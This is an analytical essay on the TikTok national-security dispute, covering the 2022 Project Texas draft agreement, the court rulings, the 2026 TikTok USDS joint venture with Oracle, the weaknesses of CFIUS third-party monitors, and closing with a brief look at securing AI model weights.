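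The draft was meant to get around this shortage by giving Oracle the daily work. Simkins wrote that Oracle had decades of experience with complex data and government customers, and that none of the government's witnesses had given a specific reason why it could not do the job. He thought it would be surprising if Oracle accepted such visible duties while feeling unable to perform them. This is one of his weaker arguments, because Oracle would be paid for the work and companies sometimes take on contracts they later struggle to fulfil. His more convincing point was that Oracle would not have to rely on code review alone, since it would also control the network, decide who had login credentials and keep records of the traffic.

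Newman argued more broadly that no monitor can make up for a lack of trust. He contrasted TikTok with a Chinese-owned business near a military base, where CFIUS could ban Chinese citizens from the site, put an independent guard at the gate and have someone check the logbook against the camera footage. An inspector can see whether a company has obeyed such a rule, but TikTok's permitted and forbidden activities could look identical from outside. TikTok would also never have agreed to stop collecting American data, and the agreement would have had to last indefinitely in an industry that changes fast.

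Newman gave several reasons for distrusting ByteDance. One was that in 2018 its founder publicly apologised for not letting socialist values guide the company's technology, and promised to hire thousands more censors. The apology shows how quickly the company gave way to official pressure in China, although almost any company operating there would have done the same. Newman also cited a complaint that the FTC had referred to the Justice Department in June 2024, alleging that TikTok and ByteDance had broken a children's privacy law despite a 2019 settlement with the agency. A company's record under an old agreement is better evidence of whether it would keep a new one, but in July 2024 the complaint was still an allegation.

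Simkins thought it was a mistake to treat the threat from China as a reason the agreement would fail. Since the agreement existed because of that threat, he thought the right question was whether China could still carry it out once the protections were in place. He also wrote that the government would have seen more of TikTok's workings than of any other large social network's, so China would probably find it easier to manipulate TikTok's competitors.

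This logic is sound, but Newman could accept it and still reject the draft. The government has to trust the company to comply wherever the monitor cannot see what it is doing. Newman thought this unseen part was large, while Simkins thought Oracle's controls made it small. The argument about trust therefore depends on the earlier ones about code, content and data.

TikTok emphasized the "kill switch", the government's power to suspend the app. Newman replied that the draft allowed only a temporary stop, and only for a specific list of violations. Most of these were obvious, such as failing to pay Oracle or installing unreviewed code. The government could not suspend the app on the grounds that its intelligence agencies suspected the algorithm or thought that China had access to Americans' data. TikTok could have fought each of the several steps in the process in court, and officials would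 also have had to learn of the danger in time.

These limits make the switch much less useful against secret misconduct, which was what worried the government. It would still have been a powerful threat against open defiance. If ByteDance had refused to let Oracle see the code, for example, the government could have suspended a business with 170 million American users, a far heavier sanction than any fine CFIUS has imposed. An unlimited switch would also have been a problem, because officials could have shut down a major platform for speech on suspicion alone.

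### How the courts handled the dispute

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of April 2024 banned app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok starting 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users argued that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The draft agreement mattered as a possible alternative to the law because, under the strictest constitutional test, the government may not restrict speech if a less restrictive measure would achieve its purpose.

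The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the law on 6 December 2024, holding in an opinion reprinted in the Joint Appendix that the law passed even that test. The case began in the appeals court, which decided it from written evidence and legal argument. Without a trial, lawyers could not question Newman about the 2 billion lines or Simkins about Oracle's estimate. The judges said that no dispute over "essential facts" prevented them from ruling.

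The two men flatly contradicted each other on what data the draft would let ByteDance have, but the court saw this as a difference of judgement about an uncertain risk. Officials had studied the draft for months and concluded that they lacked the visibility, resources and trust to rely on it. The judges would not second-guess those conclusions, since courts traditionally defer to the executive on national security. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed with the result but wrote separately.

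Three days later TikTok asked the court to block the law while it appealed. In its *TTI v. Garland Petitioners Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024) it argued that the government had repeatedly admitted having no evidence that China had ever manipulated what Americans saw on TikTok or misused their private data. This is a significant admission after years of investigation. The government's answer follows from Newman's reasoning. If such manipulation would look just like normal activity, a lack of evidence is little reason to think it hadn't happened. That may be true, but it also means that no amount of good behaviour could have cleared TikTok, and the judges had to assess a danger that the government itself said was almost impossible to observe.

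The Supreme Court took the case on an accelerated timetable. The question, in the words of the Department of Justice's (2024) brief, was whether the law "as applied to petitioners, violates the First Amendment". On 17 January 2025 the justices ruled unanimously that it did not. They assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and used a less demanding test than the appeals court had. They relied on the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China and did not need to settle the argument about manipulated content. They based their analysis on the public record, not the classified evidence.

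The Supreme Court gave the draft agreement little attention. It listed the draft among several alternatives that TikTok had proposed and said the government had some latitude in choosing its solution. Under the test the justices applied, a law does not fail merely because a court can think of another reasonable approach, so they could uphold the law even if Project Texas would have worked fairly well.

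The rulings are good evidence of how much freedom the government has to reject a mitigation agreement. They are weak evidence of this agreement's quality, because neither court found that the protections were sound, that Oracle would have missed a hidden change to the code, or that USDS would have given in to Beijing.

The government could have answered part of the question more cheaply than through a lawsuit by asking trusted engineers to insert harmless but unauthorised changes into an update and attempt forbidden data transfers, without warning the reviewers. The share that Oracle caught would have measured how well the code review and data controls worked in practice. This test could not have detected a quiet request from Beijing to a ByteDance executive, and might have revealed little about subtle bias in the recommendations. In their dispute over the code, Newman and Simkins cited an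 estimate and a deadline for Oracle's review, but neither cited a test of this kind.

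## TikTok's US joint venture and Oracle's second role

The law that the Supreme Court upheld on 17 January 2025 was due to take effect two days later, but President Trump put off enforcing it for a year. On 22 January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal that moved TikTok's American user data, recommendation algorithm and content moderation to a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent of the company, and Oracle, which would have monitored compliance with the 2022 draft agreement as a contractor, became a part-owner.

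The venture kept most of the technical protections in the 2022 draft. But its public description of the deal mentions none of the government's main powers under that draft, which were to approve the directors, receive compliance reports and suspend the app. The contracts behind the deal do not appear to be public, so they may still include some of these powers.

### A year of delays

President Trump's first order told the Attorney General not to enforce the ban for 75 days, according to *TikTok's Journey to the West*, a post on the law blog The Race to the Bottom. He then issued new orders every few months. Attorney General Pam Bondi also wrote to Apple, Google, Oracle and other companies covered by the ban, explaining why they could keep doing business with TikTok. *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein, 2025) criticised the legal theory in her letters,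 under which a president could set aside Congress's decisions on foreign affairs.

On 25 September 2025 the President declared in an executive order that a proposed joint venture would satisfy the law. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, told staff in December that the parties had signed the agreements. They closed the deal the day before the last delay ran out. A White House official said the US and Chinese governments had both approved it (CBS News, *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban*), but the Chinese embassy would not say whether Beijing had (The Business Times, *US lawmakers say TikTok joint venture deal needs scrutiny from Congress*).

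### Owners and directors

*TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the company's announcement as published by Silver Lake, lists three managing investors with 15 per cent each: Oracle, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. Eight smaller investors, including Michael Dell's family office, hold 35.1 per cent between them. The announcement does not give their individual shares.

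According to Chew's memo, reported by Fortune (2025), affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors were to get 30.1 per cent of the venture. They and ByteDance would together own half. This does not give ByteDance half the votes, because the affiliates have their own interests. But because they also have money in ByteDance, they have less reason than a complete outsider to fight ByteDance over a suspicious software update.

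The board has seven members:

- Chew, who still runs TikTok worldwide
- one executive each from Oracle, Silver Lake, MGX and the trading firm Susquehanna, an affiliate of which is one of the smaller investors
- a senior adviser to the investment firm TPG
- Raul Fernandez, head of the technology company DXC, the only member whom the announcement calls independent

Fernandez chairs the security committee, and the only other member named in the announcement is MGX's David Scott. Adam Presser, who described Project Texas to the court in 2024, is chief executive. Will Farrell, the chief security officer, also worked at the old USDS.

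### What Oracle does now

Oracle stores American users' data and the recommendation algorithm in its US cloud. Its role in inspecting the code is less clear. According to the announcement, the venture reviews and validates the source code on an ongoing basis, "assisted by its Trusted Security Partner, Oracle", but some press reports said that Oracle does the review. An assistant might check only what the venture asks it to, unlike the inspector that Oracle was to be under the 2022 draft.

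Oracle also has more to lose by reporting a serious fault than it did in 2022, when it risked losing a large customer. Such a report would now also damage a company in which Oracle owns 15 per cent and has a seat on the board.

TikTok (2025) wrote that Oracle had two years of uninterrupted access, during which it analysed the recommendation system. That should have given the first full review a long head start, but in May 2026 Edward Markey (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, was still asking the venture whether that review was complete.

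ByteDance licenses the recommendation algorithm to the venture, which says it will retrain, test and update it on American users' data. A recommendation system combines code that people write with numbers learned from data. Training it from scratch on American data would replace those numbers, and with them any bias ByteDance had trained in, while adjusting ByteDance's trained version could leave some of that bias in place. Neither method would change the code, or the choice of what the system is built to maximise, unless engineers changed those too.

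Tech Policy Press saw more promise in retraining, because the venture could use it to remove controls that ByteDance had built to satisfy China's content laws. That is possible if the venture's engineers can find them. But by TikTok's account, USDS was already retraining on American data under Project Texas, so this was not a new safeguard in 2026.

ByteDance also kept part of the business. TikTok's global company still manages e-commerce, advertising and marketing in the United States, and the links that let Americans and foreigners see each other's videos. The announcement says the venture has final authority over moderation but does not mention heating, the manual promotion of videos, which USDS had to approve under Project Texas. If heating now counts as marketing, ByteDance could have more say over it than it had before the sale.

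### Standards and audits

Outside cybersecurity experts will audit and certify the venture's security programme. The announcement names four standards:

- the Cybersecurity Framework from the US standards institute, NIST
- NIST's 800-53 catalogue of security controls
- ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security
- the US cybersecurity agency's requirements for companies whose dealings with countries such as China could expose Americans' sensitive data

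The announcement does not name anyone outside the company who will receive the auditors' reports. It promises "transparency reporting and third-party certifications", so the public may see certificates but not the findings behind them. The venture has since obtained an ISO 27001 certificate, according to Social Media Today, but no audit report appears to be public. The certificate is useful evidence that the company manages security systematically, but it doesn't show whether ByteDance can influence the recommendations, which an ordinary security audit is not designed to test.

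The venture's other reporting has a different purpose. California's attorney general published a terms-of-service report from TikTok USDS Joint Venture that covers the second half of 2025, before the venture took over the app.

### Compared with the 2022 draft

Fortune (2026) described ownership as the key difference between the new structure and Project Texas, and noted that TikTok's old website about the project now redirects to the venture. This is about right for the technical arrangements, but the public terms also differ in who oversees the company.

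| | 2022 draft | 2026 venture, as publicly described |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | TikTok's American company, and so ByteDance | ByteDance 19.9 per cent, other investors 80.1 per cent |
| Board | Only security directors approved by the government | Mostly investors' executives, plus TikTok's chief executive |
| American data | In Oracle's cloud | In Oracle's cloud |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance writes it, USDS trains it | ByteDance licenses it, the venture retrains it |
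| Code review | Oracle, with a separate inspector | The venture, with Oracle's help |
| Compliance checks | Third-party monitor, and audits if CFIUS asked | Cybersecurity audits and certificates |
| Reports to the government | Regular reports from Oracle and the monitor | No mention |
| Power to suspend the app | Yes, for listed violations | No mention |

The new ownership addresses one of the government's main objections, that ByteDance's own subsidiary would not resist pressure from Beijing. Presser and his staff now report to a board that ByteDance, with a fifth of the shares, cannot replace, so ByteDance cannot have them dismissed for refusing its requests.

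The change of shareholders does little to answer David Newman's other objections, because it does not make the code easier to review or political instructions easier to tell from commercial ones. The venture may also depend on ByteDance's engineers for updates, much as USDS would have.

The missing government powers are harder to assess. A government that trusts the new owners has less need to approve directors or receive a monitor's reports. The executive order described the venture as subject to rules that protect national security, but it is unclear whether any agency has signed an agreement that lets it inspect the company or order it to stop. The administration could still try to enforce the 2024 law if the ties to ByteDance proved too close, but it would have to abandon the President's finding that the deal complied.

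### Does the deal meet the 2024 law?

The 2024 law allowed TikTok to stay in the United States only after a "qualified divestiture", and the President decides whether a deal qualifies. He must find that a foreign adversary no longer controls the app. An adversary's investors can meet that test by owning less than 20 per cent, and ByteDance owns 19.9 per cent. He must also find that the deal rules out any "operational relationship" between the American business and ByteDance, including cooperation on operating a recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data.

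The companies' announcements are hard to reconcile with this second test. Markey wrote that the licence was exactly the kind of continuing relationship Congress had tried to prohibit, and that the deal violated "the spirit, if not the letter" of the law. He had opposed the law because he thought compliance would force TikTok offline.

Much depends on the terms of the licence. If ByteDance handed over one copy of the code and has no further role, the President could reasonably treat the licence as part of the sale. If ByteDance's engineers send regular updates, the two companies would seem to be cooperating on the algorithm. Duffy (2026) reported in *A spin-off deal saved TikTok's US future* that the venture would "continue to license" the algorithm, which does not show which arrangement applies. Markey asked for a copy of the agreement. In an earlier letter, in November 2025, he had asked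 the President why Oracle would need to monitor the algorithm closely if ByteDance had really cut its ties. A buyer might inspect old code once for hidden faults, but continuous checks make more sense if new code keeps arriving.

The data-sharing test raises a similar problem. Americans still use TikTok's global network, and ByteDance's side manages the connection. Some information about what Americans post and watch must therefore pass between the companies, presumably under an agreement.

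Markey raised an objection to the code review that Newman had not emphasised, which was that ByteDance could hide a malicious change in an urgent security patch. The venture would then have to choose between leaving users exposed and installing code it had not fully checked. This risk exists with any outside software supplier, and a prepared company could reduce it by writing its own emergency fixes or by disabling the faulty feature until the review was done. Markey asked whether the venture had such a procedure, and what data would go back to ByteDance.

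Markey also wrote to Oracle, which he said had refused his staff's repeated requests for briefings on its role. He asked both companies to reply by 18 June 2026.

The administration's public defence is mainly that the President has made the required finding. The Justice Department also defended the venture's independence on the narrower question of whether federal employees could use TikTok on government devices. A 2022 law bans the app from those devices if ByteDance, or an entity it owns, developed or provides it. The department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that "owned" meant a controlling stake, and that ByteDance had not developed the current app because the venture was retraining the algorithm.

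The argument about ownership is reasonable, though the office conceded that comparing the two laws alone could support either reading. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* objected that ByteDance clearly still owns part of the venture and that users never had to download a new app. The argument about development is weaker because ByteDance's engineers designed the system, even though retraining changes what it has learned.

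The evidence behind the opinion matters more for monitoring. As evidence of the venture's independence and safeguards, the office relied on a letter from the venture's own general counsel, dated 6 March 2026. On 10 March, based on that letter, it advised the White House that the app no longer posed the risks behind the ban. Four days left little time for an inspection, and the office did not claim that one had taken place. On 10 August the White House budget director lifted the ban on using the app on government devices in *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026).

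A court may yet examine the deal, because investors in TikTok's competitors sued the President and the Attorney General in the D.C. Circuit on 5 March 2026. On 30 March their lawyer, Brendan Ballou (2026), asked in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* to add a former TikTok employee in the United States to the case. The employee wanted to remain anonymous because he feared that China would retaliate against his family. Ballou wrote that the employee had detailed information about a "deep and ongoing" relationship between TikTok and ByteDance. The motion does not include the date he left the company, so he may know little about how the venture has worked since January. The government did not oppose adding him but planned to ask the court to dismiss the case. The court would have to reject that request before considering whether the licence complied with the law.

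### Congress asks for answers

In March 2025, before the sale, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, John Moolenaar, said that any deal leaving ByteDance in control would be illegal (House Select Committee on China, *Chairman John Moolenaar Delivers Remarks at Capitol Hill Event*, 2025). He was milder about the actual proposal that September, calling it "an important step" but also demanding an urgent briefing (AP, *Rep. John Moolenaar, chair of China panel, demands urgent briefing*, 2025).

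When the deal closed, Moolenaar promised a public hearing on whether China could still influence the algorithm and whether Americans' data was safe. By late May 2026 Congress had not held one, according to CNA's *US senator presses TikTok US joint venture and Oracle*. After five months of negotiation, the venture agreed to send Farrell to a public roundtable scheduled for 15 September, but it withdrew on 27 August.

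TikTok said it withdrew because Meta had just settled with state attorneys general over child safety and Farrell would be unable to answer questions on that subject (Levine, 2026, *TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions*). Moolenaar replied that no part of the event concerned children, and he accused the company of avoiding scrutiny (House Select Committee on China, 2026, *TikTok Breaks Commitment to Publicly Answer Questions*). He also told Levine it was unclear whether the venture or ByteDance had made the decision. He offered no evidence that ByteDance had, but no public information allowed him to rule it out.

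In November 2026 the news site The Information reported that Farrell would appear at a public roundtable on 15 December. Reuters relayed the report in *TikTok participera à une réunion de la Chambre des représentants américaine* but could not immediately verify it. Farrell could tell the committee whether the code review is finished and whether ByteDance still sends updates. Unless the venture also releases the licence or an auditor's report, the members will have to rely on his testimony alone.

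## Paid by the company, reporting to the government

A third-party monitor reports to the government, but the company it watches pays it, so it has a financial reason to keep the company happy. The agencies approve the monitor and read its reports, and a monitor that goes easy on the company could lose their approval for future work. That safeguard depends on officials having time to notice what a report leaves out, and agencies use monitors partly because they have too few officials with that time.

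Outsiders cannot judge the arrangement by its results, because the law keeps companies' CFIUS filings confidential and monitors' reports do not appear in the public records of CFIUS or Team Telecom. The best evidence comes from research on similar roles, namely monitors in criminal settlements and government-approved directors at defence contractors.

### The monitor's two customers

Because the agencies can refuse the company's choice of monitor, a firm that wants regular work has to be acceptable to both companies and agencies. Companies may stop proposing a firm known for finding problems, and agencies may stop approving one that never reports any. These pressures are unequal because a company always knows how much trouble its monitor has caused, while officials learn that a monitor missed something only if they hear of it from another source.

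Monitoring firms, which sell the service, describe this position as a strength. Cook, Banerji and Klemencic called the monitor an "honest broker" that needs both the government's confidence and the company's trust in *Successful CFIUS Monitorships*. All three worked at Ankura, a consultancy that monitors CFIUS agreements. Cook, Levesque and Shahid (2021), also from Ankura, listed the monitor's jobs more fully in *Third Party Monitors in CFIUS National Security Mitigation Agreements*. The monitor represents the agencies inside the company and asks what officials would expect to see if they were there. It also coaches the company, supplies model policies and advises the security officer. In suitable circumstances, it can use its standing with the agencies to argue for the outcome the company prefers.

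Each of these jobs is useful, and a company new to security agreements will need help, but problems arise when one firm does all of them. A monitor that supplied the model for an access policy has to report a fault in its own work if it later finds that the policy lets the wrong people in. The Texas Law Review article *Independent Corporate Compliance Monitors as Vehicles for Restoring Social License* describes monitors in criminal cases as having a "split allegiance" because they report to both the company and the government.

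Ankura also publishes advice for companies that want to avoid penalties. In one article, based on its own monitorships, audits and investigations, it says companies often leave vague terms in their agreements undefined, do not know where all their sensitive data is, or let the data spread to systems without the required controls. The advice is sound, and following it would probably make a company safer. But Ankura acknowledged that some of its investigations help determine whether a breach deserves enforcement action. The same firm can therefore gather evidence for a penalty at one company while advising others on how to avoid one.

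The article does not suggest that Ankura has advised and monitored the same company. The more general worry is that a company under monitoring, or its lawyers, could later bring the monitor consulting work. Congress requires that a monitor owe no fiduciary duty to the companies, but the monitor may still hope for more business.

### What happened with security directors

The Pentagon's programme for foreign-owned contractors has a longer record. Andrew Verstein, then a law professor at Wake Forest University, studied it in *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (2018) through archives, freedom of information requests and interviews with officials, lawyers and directors. He counted about 400 firms with government-approved directors or proxy holders on their boards.

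The foreign investor nominates the first of these directors, and Verstein presumed that it would choose people likely to respond to its wishes. Many directors sit on several such boards, some on ten or more. Most boards pay directors a five-figure sum, though some may pay $200,000. In 1996 GAO described a director who received $50,000 for eight days' work a year. Verstein reasoned that in a field as small as intelligence work, a director with a reputation for being uncooperative could miss out on other well-paid seats. This is an inference from how the appointments work, not a finding about any particular director, but the same reasoning would apply to a monitoring firm.

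Some proxy holders have had conflicts of interest. GAO found that one ran a consulting company that did substantial business with the foreign investor whose influence he was supposed to limit. Another contractor breached its agreement by making a proxy holder its chief executive and paying him almost six times his proxy holder stipend. The Pentagon's security service did not notice immediately, and he remained a proxy holder after it did.

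The defence company BAE withheld security audit reports from the government for two years while it was a major supplier to the F-35 fighter programme, on the false ground that they were legally privileged. This case supports the CFIUS model, in which the monitor reports directly to the agencies, so the company has less opportunity to withhold a report.

Verstein also thought officials might trust these directors too readily, because most of them are retired military and intelligence officers and many once worked for the security service. Monitoring firms recruit from similar backgrounds. Cook and colleagues recommended teams that include former military, intelligence and law enforcement officers. Such people have the advantage of knowing what the agencies want. But when an agency approves its former colleagues, it has mainly established that they are competent and familiar, and it may question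 their reports less than it would a stranger's.

### Whether the government can keep the monitor honest

In *The Monitor-“Client” Relationship* (2014), Veronica Root, a law professor who now publishes as Veronica Root Martinez, argued that it can. She was writing about the monitors that companies hire under a settlement with the Justice Department or another agency after breaking the law. These monitors work out why the company failed and recommend changes, so she argued that they are partly advisers. Because a company will be more open with an adviser whose notes cannot be used against it in court, she proposed a legal privilege to protect communications among the monitor, the company and the government.

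Root took seriously the objection that this closeness would lead to "monitor capture", in which the monitor comes to see things the company's way. She answered that the government would be a party to the relationship and would see everything that passed between the monitor and the company, so collusion would be hard to hide.

The argument fits CFIUS fairly well, because its monitors report to the agencies throughout, but it is weaker in practice, because access is useful only to officials who have time to use it. Cook and colleagues presented monitors as a way for the agencies to cover more and to shift the cost from the public to the companies. Agencies are therefore likely to rely on monitors most when they have the least time to check them.

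Officials may also prefer not to hear bad news. Verstein cited GAO's finding that military contracting officers were often reluctant to end contracts with suppliers that came under foreign influence. He suggested that officials might accept special directors to keep a supplier they should have dropped. An official who cleared a deal because a monitor would make it safe could have a similar reason to believe the monitor's favourable reports. But the same official would not want to explain a major leak at a company the agency was supposed to be watching, and so would also have a reason to want to hear about problems.

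Professional rules do little to prevent monitors' conflicts of interest. *Washington Lawyer* (2019), the magazine of the District of Columbia bar, noted that the conduct rules for lawyers and clients do not apply to independent monitors. Martinez said in an interview with Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023) that some settlements exclude firms with earlier ties to the company, or bar the monitor from representing the company for a period afterwards. The American Bar Association has voluntary standards, but she knew of nothing that formally dealt with conflicts of interest for all monitors.

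CFIUS expects security officers and directors to notify the agencies promptly if another position they hold at the company conflicts with their duties. Its published list of people with this duty does not include third-party monitors, although individual contracts may impose it on them. Such a rule is limited because it relies on people to report their own conflicts, as the case of the proxy holder who became chief executive shows.

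The Justice Department has stricter procedures for choosing monitors in criminal cases, which it adopted after a scandal. Chris Christie, then a federal prosecutor, had a company hire John Ashcroft, a former attorney general, for at least $1.5 million a month. After hearings in Congress, the department barred prosecutors from picking or vetoing a monitor on their own. A committee now considers the candidates, ideally three, and a senior office must approve the choice. CFIUS's published account of its monitoring describes no comparable procedure. Even Cook and colleagues, who have a commercial interest in the current system, thought the department's process was a worthwhile benchmark for CFIUS.

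CFIUS would lose little by adopting a similar process. It could choose each monitor from several candidates the company proposes, and bar the monitor from other work for that company for some years. The monitor would then have less hope of future business from the company, though the company would still be paying it. To end this direct payment, the Treasury could collect a fee from the company and hire the monitor itself, but it might need new authority from Congress.

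### Do companies behave better with a monitor?

The best available estimate comes from *The Role of the Government‐Appointed Corporate Monitor* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023), which studied companies that had settled criminal cases through deferred or non-prosecution agreements. Under these agreements, prosecutors hold back charges if the company meets certain conditions, which in some cases included accepting an on-site monitor. Monitors were associated with 18 to 25 per cent fewer violations while they were on site, but the effect did not last after they left. Changes in the companies' ethics and compliance norms also faded.

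The comparison does not isolate the effect of monitors, because they were more common at companies with more severe offences, and some of those companies might have improved anyway after a bad period. A fall of about a fifth is useful for ordinary violations, but it is less reassuring when one violation could give a foreign intelligence service a database that nobody can take back.

This result is hard to apply to CFIUS for two reasons. A CFIUS monitor usually starts work before the company has done anything wrong, and its main concern is often the foreign owner rather than careless staff. A monitor that improves training and record-keeping could reduce careless breaches but have little effect on a determined insider. Root has warned that universal rules for monitorships may be misguided because their purposes differ so much, and the same caution applies to generalising from one kind of monitor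 to another.

The fading effect matters less for CFIUS's open-ended agreements, but it would matter more if the current administration succeeded in replacing them. A company could then pass its final inspection and return to its old habits unnoticed.

The results for defence contractors are mixed. Government inspectors rated about 19 per cent of companies with foreign-influence arrangements "commendable" in 2014, against 17 per cent of all defence facilities two years earlier. But in a 2011 report, 1.7 per cent of the foreign-influenced companies had one of the two lowest ratings, against 0.7 per cent of the others. Verstein noted that foreign-influenced companies receive closer government scrutiny, which could explain their good results even if the special directors contributed nothing. He concluded that nobody could tell from the available information whether the government was getting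 its money's worth.

### What the public can see

Section 721(c) of the Defense Production Act, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4565(c), bars the government from publishing what companies file with CFIUS and exempts the material from freedom of information requests. CFIUS says that it relies heavily on voluntary filings and that companies file more readily if they can count on secrecy. Its regulation, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Confidentiality*, covers any information "submitted or filed" under the rules, which seems broad enough to include a monitor's report. The law still lets CFIUS share information with Congress and disclose what is relevant to a legal proceeding.

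Team Telecom's work is more visible because it advises the FCC, which handles many licence applications on a public docket.

| | CFIUS | Team Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| The application | Confidential | Usually on the FCC's public docket, sometimes with confidential parts |
| The security terms | Confidential, unless the company or a court case reveals them | Many agreements are on the docket |
| Breaches | Short penalty notices, only one of which names the company | FCC orders that name the company and describe the breach |
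| Monitors' and auditors' reports | Not published | Not published |

Because of this difference, outsiders can criticise Google's cable agreement clause by clause, but not T-Mobile's. Compliance, however, is about equally hard for outsiders to see under both systems.

Some information about CFIUS agreements becomes public. TikTok's 2022 draft was released through the company's lawsuit, but no monitor had started work under it. Such lawsuits are rare, partly because courts may not review a presidential order to block a deal. Penalty notices cover only the failures that CFIUS chose to punish and publicise. The annual reports give the number of agreements and site visits but not the number of breaches that went unpunished. GAO has had much better access, and its reports in 1996, 2005 and 2024 supplied many of the facts in this field, but it describes agreements without naming the companies,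 so nobody else can follow up a particular case.

Verstein met similar obstacles at the Pentagon. The government would not release the list of companies with special directors, or the directors' names. The security service put a model agreement on its website, but one of its negotiators told him that the "real" template was on the negotiator's own computer. FAS's *Reviews of Foreign Investment in U.S. Remain “Obscure”* describes a Defense Department instruction that called for the CFIUS process to be transparent "to the extent possible" and that exempted companies' filings from disclosure.

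### The case for secrecy and its cost

The argument that courts have heard most often is that companies are more candid with monitors when the reports stay confidential. AIG, an insurer, had to accept an outside consultant under a settlement with the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. When a reporter sought the consultant's reports, AIG argued that it had disclosed so much only because it understood that they would stay confidential. A judge ordered the release of redacted versions, but an appeals court reversed the order in 2013, according to Root. Wood (2017), in *2nd Circ. Reins In Judicial Oversight of DPAs*, reported that another appeals court had held that monitors' reports under deferred prosecution agreements were not judicial records, which the public can often see.

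Employees may also be less willing to talk to a monitor if they expect their words to be published. This is a serious concern under CFIUS, where a monitor may depend on an engineer to mention that the parent company has asked for something odd. It justifies withholding the engineer's name and account from the public, but not withholding whether the monitor found a breach.

Trade secrets are a narrower problem, since an editor can usually remove them. The risk of helping attackers is harder to address. Officials refused Verstein's requests, arguing that spies and terrorists could use the information against contractors. A monitor's report that lists unrepaired weaknesses in a protected database would help an intruder. The risk should fall once the company has repaired them, and it hardly applies to basic facts such as the monitor's name or how often it tested the controls.

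Martinez also mentioned a reason that companies often leave unstated, which is that a report describing failures could help customers or shareholders sue. Companies understandably fear this, but it is a weak reason for the government to keep a report secret.

Because monitors' reports are secret, a company that has kept its promises for ten years has no independent report to show its customers, and a good monitor cannot publish its record. But failures become public through penalties or former employees who talk to reporters, as happened with TikTok. The public record therefore probably makes these agreements look worse than they are, and it gives the agencies little evidence for defending the ones that work.

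The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Watching the Watchmen* discussed a lawsuit in which the news organisation 100Reporters sought one corporate monitor's annual reports. It said the public has an interest in knowing whether settlements ensure that companies comply in future, and how well the government oversees those settlements. Both interests apply to CFIUS, which has to supervise the monitors as well as the companies.

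As a compromise, Martinez has proposed that a corporate monitor publish a short report under its own name when it leaves, explaining what it did, what the company did, and why the public should or should not trust the company. The monitor would attest that the report was true. She did not want the detailed reports that the government already receives to be published, because monitors might then deliver their findings orally. Volkswagen's settlement over cheating on diesel emissions tests is a precedent, since it required public versions of the monitor's reports.

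Her proposal would need to change for CFIUS, because a report due at the end of an open-ended agreement might never appear. A short public statement could instead follow each of the committee's two-yearly reviews. Naming the company might require its consent or a change in the law. Publishing heavily redacted reports would be a poorer solution. The Federal Trade Commission has released redacted outside assessments of companies' privacy practices, but it can withhold large parts of them, including what the company told the assessor.

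### Evidence that a monitor prevented harm

It is hard to prove that a monitor prevented harm, because there is no disaster to investigate. The most direct proof would be a dated record of a monitor finding forbidden access and the company closing it, with logs showing that nobody had taken the data. In a case like Marlink's, the record would show the monitor stopping the first unvetted employee from getting access. CFIUS could publish such an account without naming the company, as it already does for penalties.

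There appears to be no public account of a monitor keeping data from a foreign owner. Cook and colleagues wrote that monitors can correct problems in real time, but they described the service in general terms and gave no such example. CFIUS has not published one either, even in its penalty notices. Given the confidentiality rules, the lack of published examples is only weak evidence that monitors have not prevented harm.

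Researchers could learn more about the system as a whole by comparing agreements with and without monitors on how long each breach lasted before someone found it, who found it, and how much data escaped. Simply counting breaches could be very misleading. Cook and colleagues recommended monitors for high-risk buyers, large amounts of sensitive data, and companies with weak or scattered compliance systems. If CFIUS follows similar criteria, the companies with monitors will tend to be the ones most likely to have breaches, even if the monitors do excellent work. Monitors may also find breaches that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which would raise their companies' counts further.

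The Treasury's new case management system may already hold some of the necessary records, if the agencies note who found each breach and when. CFIUS could then publish the totals each year without identifying anyone. It is harder to measure how much the monitors miss, but staged breaches, like the test suggested above for Oracle, would help.

John Demers, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, said in 2020 that "far fewer" deals would clear CFIUS and Team Telecom without effective monitoring by the government and the companies. He was well placed to know what made officials willing to approve a deal, but his statement does not show whether the approved deals turned out to be safe.

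## Would such a monitor protect AI companies' model weights?

A monitor like those CFIUS uses could check who can access an AI company's model weights and whether the company follows its own security plan. Judging whether that plan could stop a foreign intelligence service would be much harder. The government also has no general power to impose a monitor on an American-owned AI company.

Weights are files, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, or retrain it to remove the limits its developer built in. A company that breaches its agreement by closing a production line can reopen the line, but nobody can take back a copied file. Some developers publish their weights, so the question concerns only those that keep them private.

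### What protecting weights requires

The usual benchmark is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It defines five security levels according to which attackers a company's defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
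| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, such as state intelligence services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

Even a company at SL5 could claim only to stop most such operations. There are 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They include stolen passwords, bribed employees, break-ins and tampered hardware. Nevo and colleagues advised companies to keep every copy of the weights on a few closely watched systems, give fewer people access, and hire outside specialists to stage test attacks.

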